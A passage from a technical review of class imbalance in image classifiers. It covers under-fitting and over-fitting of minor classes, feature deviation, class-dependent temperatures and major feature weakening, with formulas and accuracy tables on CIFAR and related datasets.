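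Giving minor-class images a larger weight in the loss has a similar effect on the order of learning. In an experiment with four digits, Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that a network trained with these weights learned all the distinctions between classes by about step 70, compared with step 183 without them. *Class-wise Flooding Regularization for Imbalanced Image Classification* (2025) reports that minor classes converge more slowly than major ones, and that the gap is larger at an imbalance ratio of 100 than at 10. It attributes the slower convergence to the scarcity of minor-class images in the batches.

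Minor classes can also remain under-fitted at the end of training if training is short. Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonized Gradient Descent for Class Imbalanced Data Stream Online Learning*, studied learners that receive examples one at a time and use each only once. They trained a linear classifier on a two-class dataset at imbalance ratios from 1 to 39 and tracked the ratio between the two classes' running sums of squared gradient lengths. Unlike in a sum of the gradients themselves, different examples cannot cancel out in these sums. The ratio stayed near 1 for balanced data. As the imbalance grew, the major class's sum increasingly outweighed the minor class's early in training, and accuracy on the minor class improved slowly. Their proposed method weights each update to keep the two sums close to equal.

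### Class size and class difficulty

Class size does not appear in the descent condition, which contains only the ratio of gradient lengths and the angle between the gradients. How hard a class is to recognise can affect both, so a drop that seems to come from imbalance might come partly from difficulty. Francazi and colleagues accept this and criticise methods that correct the loss by class counts alone.

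The objection is weaker at the first step than later, because an untrained network with no preference for one class makes similar errors on all images. Difficulty has more effect on how quickly the major-class gradient shrinks, and so on how long the minor class stays under-fitted.

The last column of the mini-batch table offers some evidence that difficulty, as well as class size, contributes to unequal gradients. If class size were the only source, scaling would add little once the batches were balanced. But scaling cut the number of updates by a further 38 to 75% in four of the five tasks, though it slowed learning on CIFAR-100. This evidence is only suggestive, because scaling also keeps steps long when gradients are small, which could speed up training by itself.

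Mustapha and colleagues made a broader comparison across 30 tabular datasets, most of which showed the drop. They used the silhouette coefficient to measure how well the classes separate. It is close to 1 when classes form tight, distinct clusters and close to 0 when they overlap. The table lists the informative cases, with the number of minor-class examples worked out from the dataset sizes.

| Dataset | Imbalance ratio | Silhouette coefficient | Minor examples | Early drop |
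|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion records | 110 (100 in the paper's own table) | 0.91 | 22 | No, both classes learned equally fast |
| Protein homology | 111 | 0.56 | about 1,300 | No, but minor class slower |
| Mammography | 42 | 0.45 | about 260 | No, but minor class slower |
| E. coli proteins | 39 | 0.46 | 7 | Yes |
| Forest cover | 13 | 0.11 | about 2,700 | No, but minor class slower |

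The mammography and E. coli sets have similar imbalance ratios and overlap, but only the E. coli set showed the drop. Mustapha and colleagues attribute the difference to the tiny number of minor-class examples in the E. coli set. Noise in the gradient's direction would explain why that number matters. Each batch held between one thirty-second and one hundredth of the data, so a mammography batch contained roughly 2 to 8 minor-class examples, while at least three quarters of the E. coli batches contained none.

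The average batch of intrusion records also held less than one minor example, so noise cannot explain the results on them. The separation between the classes is the likelier reason. If two classes activate different features, their gradients on the last layer's weights are close to perpendicular, and the descent condition holds at any ratio. These networks also used Adam, which adjusts the step size of each parameter separately. Some optimisers of this kind learn rare classes markedly differently, according to *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (2026).

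The comparison covers a few datasets that differ in many other ways, so it cannot show how much each factor contributes. It does show that a high imbalance ratio alone is not enough to cause the drop. The exception for well-separated classes probably does not apply to photographs, because images from different CIFAR classes have much in common and the drop appeared in the CIFAR runs at a ratio of only 7.

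Balanced batches remove the drop but add no information about the minor class. The gradient over its 50 training images is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all possible images of that class, and drawing the same 50 images more often doesn't reduce that error. When Mustapha and colleagues repeated minor examples to balance their datasets, recall on new minor examples generally rose, usually while recall on the major class fell, but a large gap remained on the most imbalanced sets.

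## The view that minor classes are over-fitted because their features shift between training and test

By the end of training, after the early drop, a network that fits the minor-class training images still fails on many new ones. In the feature-deviation paper, posted in January 2020 and last revised in 2022, Ye and colleagues argue that this happens because the network gives the training and test images of a minor class different features, so a last layer that separates the training images is of little use on the test images. They call this shift feature deviation. Their argument uses neither meaning of gradient imbalance, because it concerns where the features end up, regardless of what moved them.

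In their networks, as in others, the major classes had longer weight vectors in the last layer, which favours those classes. They looked beyond this layer because it still classified the minor-class training images almost perfectly. If its bias applies to all images alike, something else must explain why it causes so few errors on the training images.

Other groups saw parts of the same pattern at about this time. Li, Kamnitsas and Glocker (2019), in *Overfitting of neural nets under class imbalance*, reported that when a network has few examples to train on, its logits for unseen examples of a rare class move towards the decision boundary and sometimes cross it, while the common class seems unaffected. Byungju Kim and Junmo Kim described a discrepancy between training and test features in December 2019, and Ye and colleagues did so independently a month later. Kim and Kim were mainly interested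 in how the discrepancy affects the decision boundary.

### Measuring the shift

Ye and colleagues take a trained network and one class at a time. They run all the training and test images of the class through the feature extractor and scale each image's features to length one. Next they draw $K$ training images at random, average their features, and measure the straight-line distance from this average to the average over the test images. They repeat the draw 1,000 times and average the distances:

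$$\mathrm{dis}(c) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Big\|\,\mathrm{mean}\big(S_K\{f_\theta(x^{(c)}_{\text{train}})\}\big) - \mathrm{mean}\big\{f_\theta(x^{(c)}_{\text{test}})\big\}\Big\|_2$$

Here $S_K$ is the random draw and $R$ is 1,000. $K$ is the size of the smallest class, so at an imbalance ratio of 100 on CIFAR-10, each training average covers 50 images, whether the class has 50 or 5,000.

Without equal-sized draws, the formula would give a larger shift for small classes even if no class had shifted. Suppose the training and test features of every class scatter around the same centre, with an average squared distance of 0.1 from it. An average over 5,000 training images then typically lies about 0.011 from an average over 1,000 test images. With only 50 training images, the distance is about 0.046. The small class would seem to have shifted about four times as far because an average over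 fewer images is noisier. Drawing 50 training images from every class puts them all at about 0.046.

The formula averages the distances, not the features. If it averaged the features over the 1,000 draws first, the noise would cancel out for the large classes and the spurious trend would return. Because averaging the distances keeps the noise, a class with no shift still scores above zero. On CIFAR-100 at ratio 100, the smallest class has five images and the noise in the same example rises to about 0.14, so distances from different datasets are not comparable.

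On long-tailed CIFAR-10, the deviation between training and test features was larger for smaller classes. It also grew during training, and faster for the minor classes. Ye and colleagues found similar trends across classes on long-tailed CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They also found the trend on iNaturalist. Because its validation set has only three images per class, they moved 22 training images per class into it and kept only the 1,462 classes with enough images.

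Hou, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Compensation Residual Networks for Class Imbalanced Learning*, measured a similar shift in networks trained in two stages, with plain training first and then a new last layer fitted on balanced batches. They found that the distance between a class's average training and test features grew as the class got smaller. Two test photographs of a rare dog breed, the Chesapeake Bay retriever, drifted towards two different common breeds, the golden retriever and the flat-coated retriever. Shifts in different directions partly cancel in an average, so the distance between averages can understate how far single images move.

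### The drop in the correct-class logit

A shift in the features does harm only if it changes the logits. Since a logit is a weight vector multiplied by the features, the change in a class's average correct logit is

$$\bar z_c^{\,\text{test}} - \bar z_c^{\,\text{train}} = w_c^\top\big(\bar f_c^{\,\text{test}} - \bar f_c^{\,\text{train}}\big)$$

where $\bar f_c$ is the average of the features before scaling to length one. The lead of class $c$ over a rival $j$ changes by the same expression with $w_c - w_j$ in place of $w_c$. A shift at right angles to every such difference would cost nothing, however long it was. A much shorter shift, straight towards a rival, could cost the class most of its test images. The size of the deviation is therefore an incomplete guide to the damage.

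To measure the effect of the feature shift, Ye and colleagues averaged the logits of all ten classes over the images of each true class, separately for training and test images. On the training images, the correct logit was about equally high for every class, even though the major classes had longer weight vectors. On the test images it was lower, and it dropped most for the minor classes. For the two smallest classes, with 83 and 50 training images, it was close to or below the average logit of some wrong class. The logits of the wrong classes changed much less. Some rose, mainly those of larger classes on images of smaller ones, which explains why the network assigned many minor-class test images to major classes.

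Li, Kamnitsas and Glocker (2021) found the same asymmetry in medical scans. In *Analyzing Overfitting under Class Imbalance in Neural Networks for Image Segmentation*, they trained networks to assign a class to every pixel in four datasets, covering brain tumours, stroke lesions, abdominal organs and kidney tumours. Background pixels outnumbered the pixels of interest by ratios from about 120 to 1 for kidneys to 6,700 to 1 for kidney tumours. On unseen scans, the logits of the rare classes moved towards or across the decision boundary, while those of the background hardly moved. The shift was larger with less training data, and in the kidney scans it was largest for the tumour, the rarest class. Networks trained on less data missed more of the rare tissue, but their rare-tissue labels were about as reliable as those of networks trained on more.

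Li and colleagues suggest that a network that sees very few examples of a class can set aside some of its parameters to memorise them one by one, and that the resulting filters match new examples less well and respond to them more weakly. Common classes are harder to memorise, so the network has to build filters that work on many different examples. If this is right, the features of a new minor-class image may be shorter than those of the training images as well as pointing in a different direction. Ye and colleagues' distance would not measure the difference in length, because it scales all features to length one.

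### Balanced training and borrowed features as controls

The training and test images of CIFAR-10 come from the same collection, so a change of camera or subject can't explain the feature shift. But the classes made small might be ones whose features shift however many training images they have, or the 50 images left in the smallest class might happen to be unusual.

To check whether the shift came from what the classes depict, Ye and colleagues trained a network on the full CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images in every class. Deviation then showed no trend from class 1 to class 10, so what the later classes depict does not by itself produce a large shift.

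To check the second, they measured feature deviation on the same long-tailed CIFAR-10 images using a fixed extractor, a ResNet-32 trained on Tiny-ImageNet. Again there was no trend. The 50 images of the smallest class have ordinary features when the network has not trained on them. Ye and colleagues conclude that deviation comes from training the whole network on data with few minor-class images.

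The borrowed features did not solve the problem for the minor classes, because the classifier trained on them under-fitted those classes. This classifier was a logistic regression, which is the usual last layer with cross-entropy loss, fitted to fixed features.

Later work by Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, found a logit drop even with frozen features, where this kind of deviation cannot occur. They analysed a two-class linear classifier with enough features to separate all the training points. Test logits follow a bell curve. Training logits follow the same curve, except that every point that would have fallen short of the margin lies exactly on it, because training adjusts the classifier to fit that point. In their simulation, with 10,000 points, 4,000 features and 15% of the points in the minor class, more than half of the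 minor-class points ended up on the margin in this way.

The calculated fall in the average logit from training to test is 0.40 standard deviations if the margin lies at the centre of a class's bell curve. It is 0.03 if the margin lies 1.5 standard deviations below the centre, as it may for a major class.

Lyu and colleagues saw the same pattern with real images. They took 555 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, with a tenth of them in the smaller class, and described each by 512 features from a pretrained network that they did not retrain. Their classifier fitted every training image, whereas Ye and colleagues' logistic regression could not, probably because Lyu and colleagues had only about one image per feature, few enough for a linear classifier to memorise. Ye and colleagues had 12,406 images and 64 features from a ResNet-32, which is nearly 200 images per feature and too many for a linear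 classifier to memorise.

The minor-class logit can fall from training to test because the features shift, but also because the last layer has fitted chance details of the training images. Both may contribute in a network trained end to end, and Ye and colleagues' logit averages do not separate the two effects.

### Why re-weighting and re-sampling help logistic regression and not the network

If minor classes are over-fitted, giving them more influence in training is an odd remedy. Ye and colleagues tried it in two standard ways. They re-weighted by dividing each image's loss by the square root of its class size, so an image from a class of 50 counted ten times as much as one from a class of 5,000. They re-sampled by using balanced batches.

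With the borrowed features, re-weighting improved accuracy both on the minor classes and overall, on long-tailed CIFAR-10 and long-tailed CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 100. Logistic regression could not fit all the training images, so it had to accept more errors on some classes to reduce errors on others, and the weights changed how it balanced them.

Re-weighting and re-sampling did little for networks trained end to end. On long-tailed CIFAR-10 at ratio 100, re-weighting reached 72.6% accuracy and re-sampling 71.2%, against 71.1% for plain training, and both gains are within the variation between runs. The feature deviation of the minor classes was as large as under plain training, or larger. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, re-sampling lowered accuracy from 40.1% to 34.7%.

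Re-weighting and re-sampling have little effect on the final classifier when a network can fit every training image, because it doesn't have to trade accuracy on one class for accuracy on another. If the network gives an image's correct class a probability of 0.999, the loss is about 0.001, and multiplying that by ten raises it only to 0.01. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) attributes the small effect to the training loss no longer being a proxy for the test error as it approaches zero. The weights can still change the order in which the network learns the classes, as they did in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's experiment with four digits.

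Re-sampling also makes the network repeat images it could already memorise and shows it less of the variety in the larger classes. With balanced batches, an epoch of 12,406 images includes about 1,240 from each class, so the network sees each of the 50 images in the smallest class about 25 times per epoch and each image in the largest class about once every four epochs.

Balanced batches brought large gains to the weaker networks in Francazi and colleagues' experiments. For a ResNet-32 trained to 71% accuracy, using balanced batches to even out the total gradients per class added only 0.1 points. This is evidence against the idea that the early dominance of major classes alone determines the final accuracy of a well-trained network.

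### Class-dependent temperatures

Since they could not easily prevent the deviation, Ye and colleagues tried to prepare the network for its effect. A temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax. With class-dependent temperatures (CDT), each class has its own temperature $a_c$, which is larger for smaller classes, and the loss becomes

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp\!\big(w_y^\top f_\theta(x)/a_y\big)}{\sum_c \exp\!\big(w_c^\top f_\theta(x)/a_c\big)}, \qquad a_c = \left(\frac{n_1}{n_c}\right)^{\gamma}$$

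where $n_1$ is the size of the largest class. The setting $\gamma$ controls the strength, and $\gamma = 0$ gives plain training. At test time the network uses the ordinary, undivided logits.

Ye and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.3$ for much of their analysis. With this value, in long-tailed CIFAR-10 at an imbalance ratio of 100, the temperature is 1 for the largest class, 1.85 for the class with 645 images, and $100^{0.3}$, or about 3.98, for the class with 50 images.

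For example, a training image from that smallest class might have a logit of 6 for its own class and 4 for the largest class, with the other eight classes negligible. Under plain training, the correct class gets a probability of 88%, and the loss is only 0.13. With CDT, the loss function divides the 6 by 3.98 to get 1.5, which is well below 4. The probability falls to about 8% and the loss rises to 2.6, so training continues. If only the correct logit changes, it must reach about 24 to bring the probability back to 88%.

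The gain appears on test images. Suppose that under plain training the correct logit halves on a new image, from 6 to 3, so the major class wins with 4. If the CDT network reached 24 by lengthening the minor class's weight vector, its logit also halves, to 12, which is still three times the major-class logit.

In broad terms, CDT gave the minor classes higher correct logits than the major classes on the training images. On the test images the minor-class logits dropped, and the classes ended up much closer together than under plain training. The table gives test accuracy in per cent at an imbalance ratio of 100. Deferred re-weighting, from Cao and colleagues, applies class weights only after the first 60% of the epochs.

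| Training method | CIFAR-10, long-tailed | CIFAR-10, step | CIFAR-100, long-tailed | CIFAR-100, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.1 | 65.3 | 40.1 | 39.9 |
| Re-sampling | 71.2 | 65.0 | 34.7 | 38.4 |
| Re-weighting | 72.6 | 67.3 | 40.5 | 40.1 |
| CDT | 79.4 | 76.5 | 44.3 | 47.0 |
| CDT and deferred re-weighting | 80.4 | 79.1 | 46.7 | 47.5 |

CDT raised accuracy by 8 points on the long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 and 11 on the step version, far more than the variation between runs. But its strength, set by $\gamma$, needs tuning. As Ye and colleagues raised $\gamma$ from zero on long-tailed CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 73.2% to 79.4%, then fell to 77.2%. It fell because the major classes lost accuracy, even on their training images, while the minor classes kept gaining.

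The gains also depend on the training recipe. With the stronger 500-epoch recipe, CDT raised accuracy on long-tailed CIFAR-10 from 79.1% to 84.5%. On step-imbalanced CIFAR-100 with the same recipe, CDT raised accuracy only from 41.1% to 41.3%, and adding deferred re-weighting raised it to 52.0%.

Mor and Carmon explain that CDT can fail because its loss uses the divided logits, while predictions use the undivided ones. Suppose a major-class image has a logit of 3 for its own class and 7 for the smallest class. Dividing the 7 by 3.98 gives 1.8, so the image counts as correctly classified in the loss but is still predicted to be in the minor class. With three or more classes, CDT can therefore leave training images misclassified even when a linear classifier could separate them all. Mor and Carmon also construct problems in which CDT does arbitrarily badly at every setting while two rival corrections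 do well. In their tests on real images, CDT failed in some settings with a fixed-feature (kernel) classifier. When they fine-tuned CLIP, a large pretrained image network, CDT did about as well as one of the rivals but seemed more sensitive to tuning.

### Whether the deviation causes the errors

In a sense, over-fitting must come with feature deviation. The same last layer classifies training and test images, so if it gets nearly all the training images right and half the test images wrong, their features must differ somehow. The measurements also show that the class average itself moves, though the test features could have differed only by being more spread out. The extra movement appears in minor classes only when the network learned its features from imbalanced data.

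CDT is a weaker test of the causal claim than its scores suggest, because Ye and colleagues designed it to compensate for deviation, not to reduce it. Accuracy on long-tailed CIFAR-10 rose by 8 points while the deviation remained, so the size of the deviation alone does not determine accuracy. Ye and colleagues argue that deviation does harm by lowering the correct logit, and that a network can absorb the drop if that logit is high enough to begin with. The result is consistent with this explanation.

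The benefit of CDT fits another explanation equally well. In Cao and colleagues' bound, a class with few images needs a larger margin simply because it has few images, with no special shift in its features. CDT enlarges the margin of minor classes, so it should help under this explanation too.

Mor and Carmon's two-class result gives a reason to doubt that larger logits fully explain CDT's benefit. In a two-class linear classifier trained to convergence, the choice of temperatures doesn't affect the predictions. The two weight vectors point in opposite directions, so one logit is positive exactly when the other is negative, and scaling either one never changes which is higher. Yet Lyu and colleagues' experiments show that a minor class can have a logit drop as easily with two classes as with ten. In the two-class setting, at least, CDT doesn't help with this drop. With more classes, it helps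 by moving the boundaries between them, which corrects the last layer as much as it compensates for feature deviation.

CDT recovers 8 of the 22 points that long-tailed training loses relative to training on the full CIFAR-10, and features may well account for a good part of the remaining loss. When Ye and colleagues swapped last layers between balanced and imbalanced networks, imbalanced features did more harm than an imbalanced last layer. They tested the effect of feature deviation more directly in *Procrustean Training*, using major feature weakening (MFW) to reduce it by mixing the features of major-class images with those of other images during training. Deviation fell and accuracy rose, although MFW also changes the gradients and the order in which the network fits the classes.

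Even if deviation is a cause, the two controls do not show what produces it. The balanced network had 5,000 images of every class, which removed the shortage of images along with the imbalance. The shortage alone could produce deviation. *OFBD* (2026) argues that a few training images poorly sample the backgrounds a class appears against, with an error that shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of images, and that this can shift the features of small classes further than those of large ones.

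## The view that early under-fitting causes large feature gradients and then over-fitting

The early-gradient account explains why a network fits the minor classes late, while the feature-deviation account describes how it fails on their test images at the end of training. In *Procrustean Training* (2021), Ye and colleagues connected the two by arguing that the late fitting causes the deviation.

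On this view, the network fits the major classes first and labels most minor-class training images as major. To correct these errors, training must push the features of minor images across the class boundaries, so the per-image feature gradients become much larger for minor images than for major ones. The large gradients push the features further than necessary, and the network achieves this by learning distinctions that hold for the training images but not for new ones. As a result, the features of many minor-class test images stay near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

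In this account, "gradient imbalance" means that a single minor-class image has a larger feature gradient than a single major-class image. The opposite imbalance, in which the major classes have the larger total gradient, can explain why the network fits those classes first, but Ye and colleagues observe this order without explaining it.

### Major classes first, and minor images labelled as major

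Ye and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on long-tailed CIFAR-10 at an imbalance ratio of 100. After each epoch, they recorded its training accuracy on the largest class (5,000 images) and the smallest (50 images). Accuracy on the smallest class approached 100% only near the end of training.

They also tracked a "classification ratio" for each class, which is the number of training images the network assigns to the class divided by the number that belong to it. In the early epochs, the ratio was well over 100% for the largest class and close to zero for the smallest, so the network hardly ever predicted the smallest class. By the end, both ratios were near 100%.

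We can't tell from the ratio which class the 50 images were assigned to, but even if all of them went to the largest class, its ratio would rise by only one point. Most of the excess must come from the eight classes in between, which hold 7,356 images, so images from classes of moderate size are also assigned to the largest class early on.

The order of learning is the best-supported part of the account. Francazi and colleagues, Zhao and Thrampoulidis, and Mustapha and colleagues all saw the same order in other networks and on other data. Rubruck and colleagues suggest that the early phase in which networks learn only the class frequencies contributes to this order.

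### Measured feature gradients

Ye and colleagues computed the length of each training image's feature gradient after every epoch and averaged it within each class. Under plain training, the average was much larger for the smallest class than for the largest.

They took this measurement at the output of the second of the network's four groups of layers, not at the final features, which enter the last layer. The gradient at the final features passes back through the upper layers before it reaches that point, and those layers can stretch it more for some images than for others. The measured gap therefore does not prove that an equal gap exists at the final features. Cross-entropy gives a separate reason to expect a gap there, because the gradient at the final features is proportional to the network's error on the image, and early in training that error is close to 1 for most minor images.

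The curves cover only the two extreme classes. If the account is right, the smaller of the eight classes in between should be fitted later and show larger gradients and more deviation. The group's earlier paper showed that deviation increases as classes get smaller, but Ye and colleagues published no such comparison for gradients.

### Why large gradients might push features too far

A large gradient explains why the features of a minority-class image cross the boundary, but it is less obvious why they should travel too far, because the gradient shrinks as they move. In the two-class case, the length of the feature gradient is the probability given to the wrong class times the length of $w$, the difference between the two weight vectors. That probability might start at 0.9 for a misclassified image, but it is 0.5 at the boundary and 0.1 once the network gives the correct class a probability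 of 90%.

Ye and colleagues attribute the over-fitting to what the network learns while correcting its early errors on rare classes. Training can move features only by changing parameters that all images share. To move the features of 50 rare-class images out of a region that holds those of thousands of major-class images, the network can use anything that sets the 50 apart, such as a background colour that several of them have in common. New images of the class may lack that colour, and their features then stay among those of the major classes.

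This view is plausible, but it is the least tested part of the argument. Ye and colleagues do not define how far the features needed to move, so they cannot measure whether they moved too far. Their evidence comes from plots of the features in a small experiment and from a training method that reduces the gradients.

### Four classes with two-dimensional features

For the small experiment, Ye and colleagues took four CIFAR-10 classes and kept 5,000 training images in each of two classes and 50 in each of the other two. The test set had 1,000 images per class. They added a layer to a ResNet-32 to reduce the features to two numbers per image, so they could plot the features and class boundaries exactly as the last layer used them. They trained for 200 epochs, lowering the learning rate gradually from 0.1.

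| Epoch | Plain training | Major feature weakening (MFW) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | The network labels every minor training image as major | |
| 60 | | Most minor training images are on the correct side of the boundary or close to it, and major features stay near the boundary |
| 160 | Training images are almost perfectly separated, but most minor test images lie near a boundary with a major class or beyond it | Minor training images stay closer to the boundaries, and training and test features overlap much more |

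Test accuracy was 78.30% for plain training and 83.65% for MFW. Since the two major classes can score at most 100%, the two minor classes must have averaged at least 56.6% under plain training and at least 67.3% under MFW. Many of the minor test images that the plain network classified correctly were correct by only a small margin.

The plots are consistent with each stage of the account, but they cannot establish cause. Even if a shortage of images alone produced the deviation, a network would still fit the minor classes late and misplace their test images. To test the causal claim, Ye and colleagues had to change the course of training, which is the purpose of MFW.

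### How major feature weakening works

MFW makes the major classes harder to fit, so the network does not learn them much faster than the minor classes.

The method splits the feature extractor into a lower part $g$, which turns an image into intermediate features, and an upper part $h$, which turns these into the final features. Each training step has five stages:

1. Draw a batch of images at random, as in plain training.
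2. Shuffle a copy of the batch, so that every image gets a random partner.
3. For each image, draw a number between 0 and 1 from a beta distribution, whose shape depends on a setting $\alpha$. Multiply it by a weight $s$ that depends on the size of the image's class. The result is the mixing proportion $\lambda$.
4. Replace the image's intermediate features with a mixture of its own and its partner's:

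$$\tilde g_1 = (1-\lambda)\, g(x_1) + \lambda\, g(x_2)$$

5. Pass the mixture through the upper layers and train on it with the first image's label, unchanged.

The weight $s$ is close to 0.5 for the largest classes and close to 0 for the smallest. Major images therefore lose up to half of their features, while minor images lose almost none. Images are left unmixed at test time and when Ye and colleagues measure training accuracy.

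The weight follows an S-shaped curve in the class size $n_c$:

$$s(n_c) = 0.5 \times \sigma\!\left(\frac{n_c - \mu}{\beta\gamma}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1, and $\mu$ and $\gamma$ are the geometric mean and standard deviation of the class sizes. For CIFAR-10 at ratio 100, the geometric mean is 500 in both the long-tailed and the step version, so the weight reaches its halfway point at a class size of 500. The setting $\beta$ controls how sharply the weight rises. Ye and colleagues used 2 on long-tailed sets for a smooth transition and 0.01 on step sets for an abrupt one.

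Mixup, the best-known method of mixing the features of two images, also mixes their labels, which encourages the network to behave smoothly between training examples. MFW keeps the original label, so the network must still classify a mixture of 60% car features and 40% dog features as a car.

### How the mixing shrinks the minor-class gradient

Consider a batch of two images, a major-class image $x_1$ with label 1 and a minor-class image $x_2$ with label 0. Assume for now that the upper part of the network passes the intermediate features unchanged to the last layer. Let $p_2$ and $\tilde p_1$ be the major-class probabilities that the network gives to $x_2$ and to the mixture. Without mixing, the gradient at the minor image's features is $p_2\,w$.

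With mixing, the minor image's features also appear inside the major image's mixture, with weight $\lambda$, so the loss on the mixture sends back a gradient of its own. The total is

$$\nabla_{g(x_2)}\ell = \big(p_2 - \lambda\,(1-\tilde p_1)\big)\,w$$

The two terms have opposite signs because the two images have opposite labels. The first moves the minor image away from the major class, while the second, which comes from the major image, moves it towards that class. As long as the network misclassifies the minor image, $p_2$ is above 0.5. The second term cannot exceed 0.5, so it shortens the gradient without changing its direction.

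Suppose the network wrongly scores the minor image at 0.9, so the image's gradient is $0.9w$. If MFW mixes the image at 0.4 into a major image and the network scores the mixture at 0.6, the second term is $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$, and the gradient falls to $0.74w$.

This example overstates the method's effect. When the features go straight to the last layer, the mixture's logit is the weighted average of the two images' logits. To get a mixture scored at 0.6 from a minor image scored at 0.9, the major image must score about 0.31, so the network misclassifies it. A major image that the network has already fitted, with a score of 0.99, gives a mixture scored at about 0.97, and the minor gradient falls only from $0.90w$ to $0.89w$. In the early phase, when the network labels everything as major, mixing in a minor image therefore lowers a major image's score very little. The formula gives a substantial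 reduction in the minor gradient only later, once some minor images have moved away from the major class.

In real networks, Ye and colleagues mix two images at a middle layer, and the layers above may give the blend a much lower score than either image alone. The algebra then also requires the gradients that travel back from the minor image and from the mixture to point in similar directions. Ye and colleagues state this condition in the supplement but report no measurement of whether it holds.

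The second is that few mixtures include a minor image. On the step set at ratio 100, a batch of 128 contains about one minor image. That image is almost always mixed with a major image, as the derivation requires, but the other 126 or so mixtures combine major images with each other. These mixtures slow the fitting of the major classes but do not directly change the gradient of any minor image.

### What MFW achieves

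The main tests used ResNet-32 networks with mixing after the second group of layers. Ye and colleagues found that MFW kept the training accuracies of the largest and smallest classes closer together throughout training and notably narrowed the gap between their feature gradients. Feature deviation still grew during training, but for the smallest class it stayed much lower than under plain training on both the long-tailed and step datasets.

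The table gives test accuracy in per cent at ratio 100, and the gain over plain training in percentage points at three ratios.

| Training set | Plain, ratio 100 | MFW, ratio 100 | Gain at ratio 10 | Gain at ratio 100 | Gain at ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, long-tailed | 71.1 | 78.5 | 2.6 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, step | 65.3 | 80.1 | 4.5 | 14.8 | 15.4 |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | 40.1 | 44.7 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
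| CIFAR-100, step | 39.9 | 46.9 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 3.8 |

Adding deferred re-weighting raised accuracy by another 1.3 to 1.5 points at an imbalance ratio of 100. On the CIFAR-10 step set, average test accuracy on the minor classes rose from about 40% to over 60%, while accuracy on the major classes fell slightly.

MFW does not always score highest. On long-tailed CIFAR-10 at ratio 100, it scored slightly below class-dependent temperatures (CDT), which do not reduce deviation. On long-tailed Tiny-ImageNet at the same ratio, it reached 35.4%, compared with 33.8% for plain training and 37.9% for CDT. Its gain on long-tailed CIFAR-10 at ratio 100 was 3.6 points with DenseNet-121, half the gain with ResNet-32.

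On long-tailed CIFAR-10 with more extreme imbalance ratios, MFW improved on plain training by 1.1 points at a ratio of 500 and 5.5 points at 1,000, both smaller gains than at 200. Ye and colleagues write that its advantage over CDT grows with the ratio, and at 1,000 MFW is three points ahead. The smaller gains over plain training are hard to reconcile with the idea that MFW removes the main harm that imbalance does.

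### Why step imbalance should benefit most

Ye and colleagues attribute the large gains on step-imbalanced sets to competition between major and minor classes, which they expect to be strongest in those sets. Every minor class in a step set competes with major classes that are all larger by the full imbalance ratio, whereas many classes in a long-tailed set have neighbours of similar size. A method that reduces this competition should therefore help more on step sets.

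On CIFAR-10, plain training loses 22 points to imbalance on the long-tailed set and 28 on the step set. MFW recovers about a third of the first loss and about half of the second, so the greater room for improvement on the step set does not fully explain MFW's larger gain there.

Results on larger datasets are similar. Ye and colleagues built a step-imbalanced set from Tiered-ImageNet, in which 351 classes have about 1,000 training images each and 160 have five. MFW raised accuracy on it from 41.7% to 46.1%, while the best rival method reached 44.4%. On Tiny-ImageNet at an imbalance ratio of 100, MFW's gain was 4.2 points on the step set and 1.6 on the long-tailed set. On CIFAR-100 at ratio 200, however, the gain was larger on the long-tailed set.

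### Whether MFW works by shrinking gradients

If MFW helps because it shrinks the feature gradients of minor images, it should work best at the position in the network where the derivation applies best. Ye and colleagues tried it at five positions. The table gives test accuracy in per cent at an imbalance ratio of 100.

| Where the mixing takes place | CIFAR-10, long-tailed | CIFAR-10, step | CIFAR-100, long-tailed | CIFAR-100, step |
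|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (plain training) | 71.1 | 65.8 | 40.1 | 39.9 |
| Input pictures | 76.3 | 68.1 | 41.2 | 43.1 |
| After the first group | 77.3 | 72.4 | 42.3 | 44.3 |
| After the second group | 78.5 | 80.1 | 44.7 | 46.9 |
| After the third group | 77.1 | 69.8 | 43.1 | 46.3 |
| After the fourth group | 75.0 | 67.4 | 40.3 | 42.2 |

Only an averaging step separates the fourth group from the linear classifier. Because averaging is linear, the derivation holds there without the extra condition on directions. Yet this position gives the smallest gain on all four sets. On the CIFAR-10 step set, the gain is 1.6 points, compared with 14.3 after the second group, where the derivation needs the extra condition, which has not been tested.

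The step result in particular depends on mixing at one position. Moving the mixing by one group in either direction lowers accuracy by 8 to 10 points, far more than the variation between runs, and leaves MFW below CDT's 76.5%. Ye and colleagues do not explain why the second group is so much better. They report gradients and deviation only for that position, so it is unknown whether the other positions give lower accuracy because they shrink the gradients less.

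A rival explanation is that MFW acts as noise. Its mixing randomly changes the major features in every batch, and such noise often reduces over-fitting regardless of class sizes. Ye and colleagues compared MFW with mixup and with a version of mixup that works on intermediate features. Both did far worse, reaching 66.2% and 65.4% on the CIFAR-10 step set, so not just any noise is enough. But both versions of mixup also differ from MFW by blending the labels and treating all classes alike. A cleaner control would keep the labels fixed and mix the features of every class equally.

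The weight curve settings partly answer this. On the step set, an abrupt curve, which weakens only the major classes, gave higher accuracy. On the long-tailed set, a smoother curve did better even though it also weakens smaller classes somewhat, so favouring the minor classes as strongly as possible was not the best choice there.

MFW also changes the last layer. In the two-class case, the gradient on $w$ is

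$$\nabla_w \ell = \big(p_2 - \lambda(1-\tilde p_1)\big)\,g(x_2) \;-\; (1-\lambda)(1-\tilde p_1)\,g(x_1)$$

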